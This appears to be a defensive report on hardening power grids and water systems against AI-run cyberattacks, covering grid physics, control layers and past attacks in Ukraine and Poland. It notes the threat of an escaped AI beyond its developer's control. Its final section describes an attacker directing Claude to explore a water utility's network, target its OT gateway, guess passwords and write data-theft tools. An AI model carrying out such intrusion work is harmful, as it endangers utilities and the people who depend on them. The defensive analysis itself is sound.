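# Hardening the Power Grid and Other Critical Infrastructure Against AI-Run Attacks, Including by an Escaped AI System

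## How does a power grid work, and what controls it?

Electricity, water, health care and communications are critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure endangers a society. People could use advanced AI systems to attack them. An escaped AI system, one its developer can no longer supervise or stop, might also attack them on its own. Hardening infrastructure means changing its equipment, networks and working practices so that such attacks fail or do only damage that engineers can repair quickly.

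The power grid is this report's main case because all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical run on electricity (Knake, *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*). The United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, called the threat "escalating and intensifying" (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). He thought hackers were probably already inside the office networks of some infrastructure operators, waiting. How much they could do from there depends on the physics of the grid and on the chain of devices between an office computer and a circuit breaker.

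An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on data instead of writing rules by hand. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy on suitable computers. A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it take many steps towards a goal by itself. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. Grid operators make little use of AI from hour to hour. *AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that only 23 percent of operators in an International Energy Agency survey used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. The threat comes mainly from AI systems that would reach the grid's controls from outside.

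### From the power plant to the socket

Most power plants spin a generator, which produces electricity at a fairly low voltage. A transformer at the plant raises the voltage, because a line carrying the same power at a higher voltage carries less current and so loses less energy as heat. Transmission lines typically run at 110,000 volts or more, and some at 765,000, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the Electricity Grid Works*. They end at substations, fenced yards where other transformers lower the voltage. Substations can also hold switching, protection and control equipment, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Distribution lines then carry the power through streets and villages, and small transformers near customers lower the voltage a final time.

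Transmission lines form a mesh, so power can usually take another route if one fails. Distribution lines mostly branch like a tree, and a fault on one cuts power to everything beyond it. This is why a fallen tree limb can black out a street but almost never causes a statewide outage.

The American grid is large and has many owners. Around 2016 the U.S. Energy Information Administration counted more than 7,300 power plants and 145 million customers; Knake gives 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations. Three interconnections cover the lower 48 states: one east of the Rocky Mountains, one west of them, and one in Texas. Only small amounts of power pass between the interconnections. A failure can spread within an interconnection far more easily than from one to another.

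### Why supply must match demand every second

A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so at every moment the plants have to produce what customers use plus what the lines lose. Frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, shows whether production matches that total. It is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. All the conventional generators on an interconnection turn in step, and NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) likens them to a single large machine. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the bulk power system, which includes large plants and high-voltage lines but not local networks.) If customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and frequency falls. If the plants supply too much, the generators speed up and frequency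 rises.

Inertia keeps that fall from being instant. When a plant suddenly drops out, customers go on drawing the same power, and for a few seconds the generators still turning make up the difference from the energy of their rotation. Engineers measure this stored energy with the inertia constant H, the number of seconds a generator could deliver its full rated power from its rotation alone. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives a range of 2 to 7 seconds for typical plants.

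The textbook formula for the rate at which frequency first falls is

ΔP · f0 / (2 · H · S)

where ΔP is the missing power, f0 the normal frequency and S the total rated capacity of the generators that are turning. H times S is the stored energy. The 2 comes from the physics of rotation: energy goes with the square of speed, so a generator that gives up 1 percent of its energy loses only half a percent of its speed.

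In an ordinary large failure, a 3 GW plant might trip, or disconnect suddenly, on a 300 GW system running at 60 Hz with H = 4 seconds. The formula gives a frequency drop of 3 × 60 / (2 × 4 × 300), or 0.075 Hz per second, so after one second the frequency is about 59.93 Hz. With no response, it would take nearly seven seconds to reach 59.5 Hz, where equipment in most of the United States begins to cut customers off. Other generators respond well before that, and hardly anyone notices. Continental Europe's planners also work with a 3 GW loss, and ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, does not regard lower inertia as critical there as long as the grid does not split into separate parts.

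The same loss of generation makes frequency fall faster on a smaller grid. Denholm and colleagues consider a 30 GW system, about the average demand of Florida, that loses a 1 GW plant. Frequency falls by 0.26 Hz per second and reaches 59.5 Hz in about two seconds. If the system loses 2 GW, that takes about one second. If it loses 0.5 GW, it takes more than six seconds, partly because many motors slow down with the frequency and draw less power.

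The same arithmetic applies to the Nordic grid, which is modest in size. ENTSO-E's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025) takes the loss of Sweden's 1,450 MW Oskarshamn 3 reactor as the worst case to plan for. Operators hold enough fast reserves to keep the frequency from dropping below 49.0 Hz, and indiscriminate disconnection of customers starts at 48.8 Hz. At the lowest level of stored energy recorded in 2024, the formula gives an initial fall of about 0.3 Hz per second. At that rate, the frequency would use up the full 1 Hz margin in a little over three seconds. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor is bigger than Oskarshamn 3, so a special scheme cuts off 300 MW of demand the moment it trips.

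The size of a grid's largest plant does not increase with the size of the grid. Denholm and colleagues note that the largest loss of generation planners expect in the western interconnection is about the same as in Texas, although the western grid is more than twice the size. An attacker would have to remove about 10 GW at once to make frequency on the 300 GW system fall as fast as it does in the Florida-sized example.

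Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that do not supply inertia by themselves. As these sources replace conventional plants, frequency falls faster after a loss of generation. But inverters can react many times faster than a steam valve, and Denholm and colleagues conclude that this speed largely offsets the lost inertia if grid operators use it.

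Inertia only buys time. NERC divides what follows into stages that overlap, and the stages differ in whether they depend on a computer network.

| Stage | Time after the loss | What acts | Needs a signal from a control room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Spinning generators and motors | No |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds, starting within the first few | Governors at each plant | No |
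| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | Central software that raises or lowers the output of plants | Yes |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Dispatchers who bring further plants into use | Yes |

Like cruise control in a car, a governor measures the generator's speed and opens the steam or water valve when the speed drops. This only helps if the plant can produce more power, so operators pay some plants to run below full output. That unused capacity is one form of reserve. Under a typical setting, a generator would raise its output by its full capacity if the frequency fell by 3 Hz, and by proportionally less for a smaller drop. If every generator on the 300 GW system responded this way, losing 1 percent of capacity would lower the frequency by only 0.03 Hz. The actual drop is larger because many plants already run at full output and cannot respond.

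Governors stop the fall in frequency but don't bring it back to normal. Restoring it is the job of a balancing authority, which matches supply and demand in its area. Its software compares the power crossing the area's borders with the agreed amount, corrects for the area's duty to support the frequency, and sends plants signals to raise or lower their output. It repeats the calculation at least every six seconds.

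If all of this falls short, the last defence is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save supply for the rest. Relays do this automatically in steps as frequency falls, starting at 59.5 Hz in most of the United States and 59.3 Hz in Texas. Balancing authorities can also order rolling blackouts when they see a shortage coming. Shedding load is better than letting frequency keep falling, which the U.S. Department of Energy warns risks permanent damage to equipment and prolonged blackouts across an entire grid. Power plants disconnect to protect themselves from that damage, and this deepens the shortage.

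### How a cascade starts and what stops it

A grid can fail from too little generation or from overloaded lines. A cascading blackout, an outage that spreads because each failure overloads or disconnects more equipment, usually involves both.

Electricity spreads over every path between plants and customers, so a dispatcher cannot send it down a chosen line. When a line goes out of service, its flow immediately shifts to neighbouring lines. If one of them was already near its limit, it heats up, expands and sags, sometimes far enough to touch a tree. A protective relay, a device that automatically disconnects equipment when electrical conditions become dangerous, then switches that line off too, and its flow shifts to the remaining lines.

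Operators guard against this with a rule known as N−1, which requires that the grid be able to lose any single line, transformer or generator and keep everything else within limits. After a loss, they adjust the output of power plants, typically within half an hour, so that the grid could withstand another. The rule works, since by NERC's account generators fail somewhere every day and the public rarely hears of it.

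On 14 August 2003 the grid in northern Ohio stopped meeting the rule, and nobody in the control room knew because the alarm software had failed silently. The operators took no action while three high-voltage lines sagged into trees in just over half an hour. After another heavily loaded line tripped, the rest of the collapse took about seven minutes. The blackout, which involved no attacker, cut power to fifty million people in the United States and Canada, some for days. Knake puts the economic loss at between 4 and 10 billion dollars.

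A European case three years later ended better. On 4 November 2006 a German operator switched off a line over a river to let a ship pass. Neighbouring lines overloaded, and within seconds the continental grid split into three pieces. The western piece was short of power, so automatic load shedding cut off some 15 million households. The frequency steadied, and most people had electricity again within two hours. Shedding load early and in the right amount prevented a possible collapse of the continental grid. European planners still use the episode as a reference case, and they treat such a split as much harder on the system than the loss of any one plant.

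N−1 assumes that failures happen one at a time and by chance. That assumption is already weak in storms, since one storm can take down many lines, and it would not hold against an intruder who could act in many places in the same minute.

### The layers of control

The top level of control is the control room, where dispatchers use software called SCADA to monitor and command equipment across a region. According to NERC, most SCADA systems collect readings from each point in turn, every two to six seconds. Other control-room programs use those readings to calculate repeatedly what would happen if any one line or plant failed, so following the N−1 rule depends on accurate readings.

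Substations and power plants are one level down. A small computer in a substation gathers measurements, passes them up, and carries commands down to the circuit breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect lines. In power plants, programmable logic controllers (PLCs) directly control much of the equipment. A PLC is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or switches many times a second.

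Protective relays are closest to the wires. They take their own measurements and can signal a breaker to open within a few hundredths of a second, without outside instruction. Early relays were electromechanical, but most new ones are computers whose settings engineers can change over a network.

The effects of a failure depend on the layer. If a control room loses its displays and controls, the grid keeps running for a while because governors and relays work automatically, but operators can't see trouble that builds over tens of minutes, as in Ohio. A command to open breakers cuts power to customers, but somebody can close the breakers again. Tampering with relays is more serious, because a relay with wrong settings can switch off healthy lines or leave a failing machine connected until it burns out. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT)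 Security* (2023), the standard American reference, covers each of these in its list of possible incidents: loss of view and of control, false readings that lead operators to take harmful action, and interference with the systems that protect equipment.

### Why these computers differ from office computers

Operational technology, or OT, is the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. In office IT, the main concern is often stolen information. For OT, NIST ranks safety first, followed by the correctness of data and commands and the availability of the system. Confidentiality comes last, because stealing a temperature reading does little harm, while falsifying it may injure someone.

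Control equipment also differs in age, because utilities buy it to last as long as the machinery around it, which can mean decades. Knake writes that many control systems were built on general computing technology from a generation ago, without security in mind, and cannot be updated. Newer equipment has not reliably fixed these problems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found smart-grid devices that could not verify an administrator's identity at login or keep the records an investigator would need.

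Even where a software fix exists, installing it is slow, because a faulty patch to a turbine controller can stop the turbine. NIST advises operators to test patches under field conditions first and then install them quickly, but many operators wait for a planned outage, when the equipment is off anyway. For a large power plant, that may come once a year or less. As a result, a known weakness that an office would fix in a week can stay open in a power plant for many months.

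A control device usually performs a single function and communicates with a few other devices in a regular pattern, so unusual traffic should be easy for defenders to notice. Knake says this should make OT relatively simple to protect in theory, but that old equipment and thin budgets make it harder in practice.

OT was once protected by isolation. It used its own communication protocols and specialised hardware, and outsiders had no route to it. Then, according to NIST, companies wanted their business systems to see live plant data and their staff to reach equipment remotely, so they began to adopt standard computers, operating systems and network protocols, which were easier to connect. This saved money, since a utility that can read a remote substation from headquarters does not have to send someone there. It also created a path towards the equipment from the office network, where someone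 will eventually open a malicious attachment. The standard defence is segmentation, which means dividing a network so that access to one part gives no access to the next, but utilities apply it unevenly. Fitzsimmons worried most about small municipal utilities that serve military bases and have one person in charge of IT. NIST has begun to revise its guide, citing changes in the threats to OT, and took public comments until February 2026.

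### The part that takes years to replace

Crews could switch most equipment back on after an intruder switched it off, though perhaps slowly. Physical damage is harder to undo, and large power transformers are the worst example. Manufacturers build them largely to order, for the voltages and layout of one site, in a small number of factories that depend on a special grade of steel and skilled hand winding. A transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, so moving one takes a special railway wagon or a slow road convoy. In the shortage of the mid-2020s, buyers commonly waited two to four years for delivery, as orders to meet growing demand and to replace ageing transformers competed for the same factory slots.

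Utilities keep spare transformers and share some of them, and a grid can often route power around one that is missing. Losing more transformers at once than the spares could replace would be a more serious problem. It would also make the grid harder to restart after a blackout, because restart plans assume that the equipment still works. Transformers have relays and temperature sensors to disconnect them before they overheat, so whether an attack could destroy them depends largely on whether it could defeat those protections.

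### What water systems share with the grid

Water utilities run their pumps, valves and tanks with the same kinds of PLCs and SCADA software as the power grid, often just as old. Like grid operators, they have added remote access to save on staff. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and many have no security specialist.

Water systems are physically more forgiving than the grid. NERC compares grid frequency to the water level in a utility's tanks. The grid's equivalent of stored water is the energy in its spinning generators, which in the 300 GW example could serve customers for four seconds. A town's water tower may hold enough for many hours, so operators have time to notice a fault and work the valves by hand. Towns also mostly have separate pipes, so a failure in one usually does not spread to the next. Chemical dosing leaves less room for error,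 since a wrong dose can do harm before anyone sees a shortage.

Water systems also need electricity to pump and treat water. If a blackout lasts until their backup generators run out of fuel and their storage tanks are empty, the taps run dry.

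## What have cyberattacks on grids and other industrial systems done so far?

Publicly confirmed cyberattacks have cut power to homes only a handful of times, always in Ukraine. Elsewhere, attackers have broken control equipment, stopped single plants and disrupted town water supplies. The United States and its allies believe that Chinese state hackers have secretly kept access to American networks that they could disrupt later.

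### Blackouts in Ukraine

The first blackout came in Ukraine on the afternoon of 23 December 2015. The main official account is *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Intruders struck three regional distribution companies within half an hour of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Several people working remotely opened circuit breakers through the companies' own remote-access and control software. The companies believed the intruders had stolen staff passwords beforehand. This account is based on interviews, because the American team that travelled to Ukraine could not examine the technical evidence.

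The attackers put much of their effort into slowing the repair. They erased computers, ruined devices that connect substations to the control room, and scheduled the backup power for some servers to switch off. At one company they jammed the call centre with thousands of phone calls so customers could not report outages. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, estimates that the intruders could have had six months or more inside the networks to prepare. They got in through email attachments that office staff opened.

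The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. At one, 30 substations were off for three hours. Two months later all three were still running under constraints, but SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and reached a small share of the country's customers. Ukrainian officials soon blamed Russia's security services. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this attack and the next one. In 2021 CISA updated its alert to include the US government's attribution of the attack to Russian state hackers.

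At 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation near Kyiv lost power. The operator, Ukrenergo, switched to manual control and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018), and the outage lasted about an hour. This time the intruders had software that could send commands to grid equipment by itself, so nobody had to open breakers from a keyboard. Slowik, an analyst of industrial attacks, described the software as the first publicly known malware aimed at grid operations.

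One component of that software was meant to disable protective relays, but it did not work. Slowik argued in a 2019 reassessment that the attackers had expected crews to restore the lines quickly, as crews had in 2015, but this time without working relays. If he is right, the one-hour outage was a failed attempt to cause physical damage.

At least two more attempts followed Russia's full-scale invasion. In April 2022 Ukraine's government computer-emergency team and the Slovak security firm ESET stopped a newer version of the same software before it could switch anything off. A Ukrainian energy official estimated that about two million people would otherwise have lost power. On 10 October 2022, the day of a mass missile attack, intruders opened breakers at substations and caused an outage. Two days later they erased office computers. The American security firm Mandiant investigated the attack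 and, in findings published a year later, blamed Sandworm, the security industry's name for the GRU unit behind the earlier blackouts. Mandiant estimated that the intruders may have had access to the control system for up to three months. It did not publish the location of the outage, how long it lasted or how many customers lost power.

The missiles did far more harm. President Zelensky said on 18 October that eight days of strikes had destroyed 30 percent of Ukraine's power stations.

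### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to wreck computers and control equipment across the Polish energy sector. They asked for no ransom, and CERT Polska, the national computer-emergency team, compared the attacks to arson. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

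The attackers reached the substations that connect the farms to the grid and damaged the remote terminal units, the small computers that link a substation to its control room. In two cases they also disabled protective relays. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept producing. According to an American alert quoted by CyberScoop, production continued, but the system operator could not monitor or control it as designed.

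CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to go further and interrupt generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the Polish system. The second judgement is easy to believe, because the farms would need to average 100 MW each to match the 3 GW loss that continental Europe's planners prepare for.

At the large heat plant, suspicious activity had begun in March. By December the attackers had administrator accounts and launched a program to destroy data across the plant's network. The antivirus software did not detect it, but a separate tool that monitors for suspicious behaviour halted the program on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The attackers tried a modified version the same day, and that failed too. They manually destroyed data on the disks of at least one server, but the plant kept supplying heat.

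They got further at a smaller plant, which heats homes for about 50,000 people, and the public did not learn of it for months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at about seven in the morning. At about 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and restoring their programs from backups. Maintenance work was under way, so the plant's managers assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others, but took more than three months to confirm it. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

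The intruders reached the heat plant through a wind farm. Both sites had equipment on a private mobile network that a distribution company managed. The network did not isolate its members from one another, so a weakness at one company opened a path into another. CERT Polska asked other organisations that use such networks and found that this arrangement is common in Poland. It believes many operators abroad have it too.

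Investigators disagreed at first about who was responsible. CERT Polska traced the servers and routers used in the attack to a group that security firms call Berserk Bear, among other names, and that the FBI links to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Online.ua's *Poland accuses Russia of cyberattack on energy facilities* reports that ESET, which studied the destructive program, pointed to Sandworm. CERT Polska also saw similarities to Sandworm's tools but thought them too general to show whether Sandworm took part. In July 2026 Britain and EU member states attributed the attack to Centre 16, on the same day as their first joint package of cyber sanctions. The Record notes that CERT Polska's follow-up report did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant, although the route through the wind farm makes a separate culprit unlikely.

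The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, which announced the attribution, warned that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, and Euronews' *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign* (2026) gave the same figure. The Polish technical reports do not support it. Their nearest number is the "almost half a million" customers who depend on the large plant for heat, and losing heat in a Polish winter would be serious but is not a blackout. The attack on that plant targeted data on computers.

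Polish officials made the opposite mistake and were too reassuring. In January 2026 Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that "at no point was critical infrastructure threatened", meaning the transmission network, according to Computer Weekly's *Russia’s cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert*. That may be true of the transmission network, but attackers had stopped a turbine two weeks earlier, which came to light only in the follow-up investigation.

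### Water, a British power plant and French refrigeration in 2026

Attacks on smaller targets often don't take months of preparation, because some owners connect PLCs directly to the internet. In November 2023, hackers tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into one such controller at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff ran the station by hand and the town kept its water. American agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices of the same make, 34 of them in the US water sector.

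In 2026 a new Iran-linked campaign targeted exposed PLCs, and in July attackers hit about 30 water systems in Minnesota. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* reports that in some American towns the attackers changed the water pressure and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution, since low pressure can let dirty water seep into the pipes. Officials also warned that the hackers had an AI-generated script for attacking one common type of device.

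At around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly broke into a British power plant, which then shut for four days. Axios relayed this account from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, and it is much less detailed than the account of the Polish attack. The public does not know what kind of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached. The shutdown did not affect Britain's wider supply, as one would expect under the N−1 rule when a single plant is lost. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

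In October an attack hit refrigeration in French supermarkets. These systems also run on industrial controllers, and a shop can lose its chilled food within hours if they fail. Few people would think of them as critical infrastructure, and no regulator sets security standards for them like NERC's for the bulk power system.

### Access kept for later

Unlike the attackers in the cases above, some intruders get into a network and then wait, which security agencies call pre-positioning. A country that keeps such access could use it in a crisis, or simply let its opponent worry that it might.

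In May 2023 Microsoft disclosed the activity of Volt Typhoon, a group that American officials link to the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies and several allies reported that the group had broken into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. Its choice of victims and its behaviour looked little like ordinary spying, and convinced the agencies that it wanted to be able to reach the operational technology and disrupt it in a conflict with the United States. China denies any involvement.

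The group is hard to find because it brings in little software of its own. It logs in with stolen accounts and uses the administration tools already on the computers, so its traffic looks like the IT department's work. The electricity and water utility of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, learned of the intrusion when the FBI called in November 2023. The security firm Dragos found that the intruders had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days and had taken information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which thieves looking for money would be unlikely to want.

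The damage Volt Typhoon could do is uncertain, because access to an office network does not give control of a breaker and nobody outside the group knows how many of its victims it could harm on a given day. But the Ukrainian and Polish attacks began with months of quiet access that would have looked, to anyone watching the network, much like what the agencies describe.

### The pattern

| Case | Who blames whom | Effect on the public | Damage | Recovery |
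|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Ukraine and the US blame Russia | About 225,000 customers without power | Computers and substation communication devices | Hours; constrained operation for at least two months |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | The US blames the GRU | Outage around one substation near Kyiv | No lasting damage to grid equipment known | About an hour |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Mandiant blames the GRU | Outage of undisclosed size | Data on office computers | Undisclosed |
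| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Britain and EU states blame the FSB | None | Remote terminal units, some relays | Undisclosed; production never stopped |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, December 2025 | No separate attribution | None | Control and communication devices | Short outage of the turbine |
| US water systems, 2026 | Axios reports suspected Iranian hackers | Pressure changes and boil-water notices in some towns | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
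| British power plant, 2026 | The Telegraph blames Iran-backed hackers | None | Undisclosed | Four days |

Attackers got in by ordinary means, which in published investigations include email attachments, stolen or factory-set passwords, remote logins that required only a password, and equipment exposed to the internet. The effects stayed local, and even the largest confirmed outage, in Ukraine in 2015, barely affected the country as a whole. Interruptions of publicly known length lasted hours or a few days, because staff could operate the equipment by hand or restore it from backups. Attackers destroyed many small devices, but there is no public case of them destroying a large power transformer.

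### Does the record predict the next attack?

The number of past attacks is too small to predict much. The record includes five attacks on the electricity systems of Ukraine and Poland, counting one attempt that Ukraine stopped, and none caused a national blackout. If each attack had the same independent chance p of causing one, the chance of seeing none in five attacks would be (1 − p)^5, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 45 percent. Five attacks without a national blackout are what one would expect if the danger were small, but they would not be very surprising if it were large.

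The record is also incomplete. CERT Polska recognised the attack on the smaller heat plant only because it already knew of others on the same day, and an isolated attack might have been recorded as a contractor's error. Some of the unexplained failures that utilities log every year are probably attacks too. These missing cases affect estimates of how often attacks happen more than estimates of how bad they can get, since nobody would overlook a national blackout, and an attack that passes for a routine fault did not do much harm.

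Some of the reasons these attacks stayed small should hold next time. The Polish grid could have withstood losing all 30 farms because its planners prepare for bigger losses, so an attacker would need to control far more generation to overwhelm it. Ukraine's distribution companies had staff who could operate the substations without computers, though a utility that has cut field crews to save money might take longer to restore power.

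Other reasons depended on the attackers. The relay component in 2016 failed because of a fault in the attackers' software. In Poland, the attackers there had the access to stop generation at the farms but did not, and nobody has established why. A more careful or determined attacker with the same access would have got a different result.

Russia's war on Ukraine is a better test of what a determined attacker can do, since by 2022 Russia had every reason to do as much damage as it could. Its hackers caused one confirmed outage of unknown size that year, while its missiles crippled much of the grid. This is evidence that it is hard to cause large-scale damage through networks, even for a practised attacker at war. The evidence applies less well to an attacker that has no missiles within range, or does not want to be seen using them, because such an attacker has more reason to put its effort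 into networks.

Waterfall Security Solutions counted just 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, but there are some signs of change. In the same article, Dragos reports that several unconnected groups have moved from looking around industrial networks to mapping how the physical processes work and how to disrupt them. It concludes that someone is telling them "to prepare to act". Both firms sell protection against such attacks, so their warnings call for some caution, but the attackers' week of reconnaissance at the smaller Polish plant fits what Dragos describes. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

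## What has kept destructive attacks rare, and is AI removing that limit?

Attackers reach industrial equipment far more often than they damage it. One explanation is that breaking into a network takes ordinary hacking skill, while wrecking a machine takes engineering knowledge that few hackers have. If so, AI could matter a great deal, because a model trained on manuals and textbooks might give that knowledge to anyone who asked.

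### Knowing how to break the machine

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but few attackers know which command will ruin the machinery the controller runs.

An attack on an Israeli food producer, made public in the second quarter of 2026, shows what such knowledge can do. An intruder used the plant's own refrigeration controls to send liquid refrigerant into the compressors, which can only handle gas and were destroyed. The intruder had also locked the operators out by changing the central controller's login. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system because the replacement compressors did not match the old ones. Profero, which handled the response, blames Cyber Isnaad Front, a name it believes is a cover for the Iranian state. Kaspersky ICS CERT,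 the industrial team of a Russian security firm, wrote in its review *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) that the attackers had "unexpectedly demonstrated a considerable understanding" of how such systems work and fail.

ZionSiphon was a similarly ambitious piece of malware, written with much less skill. It was aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants and first turned up on 29 June 2025, five days after a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran had ended, according to The Hacker News (2026). The British security firm Darktrace analyzed it and found code intended to raise chlorine and water pressure to dangerous levels, but the code could do neither. A mistake in the check for whether a computer belonged to a target made the program delete itself. Even without that mistake, the sabotage routine would only have added text to a settings file,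 and the code for communicating with controllers was incomplete. Only the part that copies the program onto USB sticks worked, and writing that takes no knowledge of water treatment.

ZionSiphon's sabotage routine only edits a text file, so it is hard to see how an activated version could have done real damage, as Darktrace thought. *Inside ZionSiphon* (Paganini, 2026) called the malware ineffective "for now". Correcting the faulty check would be easy, but someone would still have to finish the controller code and work out how a plant would respond. Kaspersky ICS CERT took the release of such a crude version as a sign of careless, immature developers. If they carelessly released an unfinished draft, ZionSiphon is weaker evidence that the knowledge needed for such attacks is rare.

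A few states have long had this kind of expertise. In 2026 the research group SentinelLabs described fast16, a sabotage program whose core dates from 2005. That is five years before the discovery of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Fast16 secretly introduced errors into engineering simulations, including simulations of explosions, and its developers evidently understood nuclear weapon design.

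Less expert people have also caused physical effects. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) mentions a cyber incident that burst a main pipeline in the Danish town of Køge, and a student in Taiwan who stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes using radio equipment bought online. Evgeny Goncharov, who heads the Kaspersky team, said in Security MEA's *Kaspersky Reports Rise in Cyberattacks on Manufacturing Sector* that targeting a factory's operational technology "is not rocket science". Preminger of the security firm Claroty told CTech that attackers in Israel are "still using simple methods", citing a supermarket where they compromised the refrigeration and all the produce defrosted.

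The knowledge an attacker needs depends on the target. Bursting a pipe or thawing a shop's food takes little knowledge, but ruining large machinery with its own protective devices takes much more. Even the relay component of the GRU's 2016 attack failed.

### What else holds attackers back

Equipment differs from site to site, and even when two plants own the same model of controller, their engineers program it for different machinery. A number that represents a tank level in one plant may represent a temperature in the other. An attacker who has learned to damage one plant must therefore study much of the next one from scratch. This limits how many plants a small team can damage at once, though it doesn't protect any single plant from a patient attacker.

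AI might weaken this limit. In a laboratory experiment by the security firm Forescout, AI helped adapt an attack from one controller to related ones. Forescout concluded that the cost and expertise this takes could fall substantially as models improve, although "substantial barriers remain". Even with an adapted attack, the attacker still has to learn what the controller runs.

Governments may also hold back because they fear retaliation, either through a similar attack or by military force. This fits Volt Typhoon's years of unused access, and it fits Russia's confirmed blackouts, which have all been in Ukraine, a country it was already fighting. The attack on Poland, a NATO member, fits less well, although the attackers did not interrupt generation at the wind and solar farms. It is hard to tell how much fear contributes, because an attacker who chooses to hold back looks the same from outside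 as one who does not know how to go further. Fear of retaliation can only restrain attackers who expect to be identified and have something to lose, which might not describe an escaped AI.

Criminals have a different reason to leave machinery alone. They can make money without touching it, mostly by using ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. In June 2026 an attack on the Australian producer Mackay Sugar halted milling, and more than two weeks passed before all three of its mills were running. Investigators found signs of an intruder in the company's IT systems, and a ransomware group claimed responsibility. The attackers did not have to learn how a sugar mill works. Kaspersky counted 163 incidents that industrial victims confirmed in that quarter and singled out only five as attacks on control systems. Hostile states were behind about three quarters of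 cyberattacks on British infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which reports a speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

Ransomware sometimes reaches control systems. In March 2026, staff at the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, found it on their SCADA server and ran the plant by hand for about 16 hours. The attackers' message contained no direct demand for money, and the city paid nothing. Criminals might take more interest in damaging machinery if AI made the engineering easier, because a company can restore data from a backup but has to wait for new compressors.

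### A water utility in Monterrey

The best-documented use of AI against an industrial target comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into nine government bodies and stole large amounts of data, using the commercial AI models Claude, from Anthropic, and GPT-4.1, from OpenAI, for much of the technical work. The security firm Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, and Dragos examined more than 350 items from one victim, the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility.

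Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that in January the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between the control systems and the office, and rated it a valuable target because it might lead to the water system's controls. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

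Claude mainly helped the attacker work faster. It identified the gateway within hours of getting access, which Dragos says takes considerably longer by hand. It also wrote a 17,000-line program for moving through the network and stealing data, and kept repairing it as parts failed. A second tool, for controlling the computers the attacker had taken over, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. But the methods were publicly known, and Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new industrial capabilities. They do make industrial systems easier to notice for someone already in the office network.

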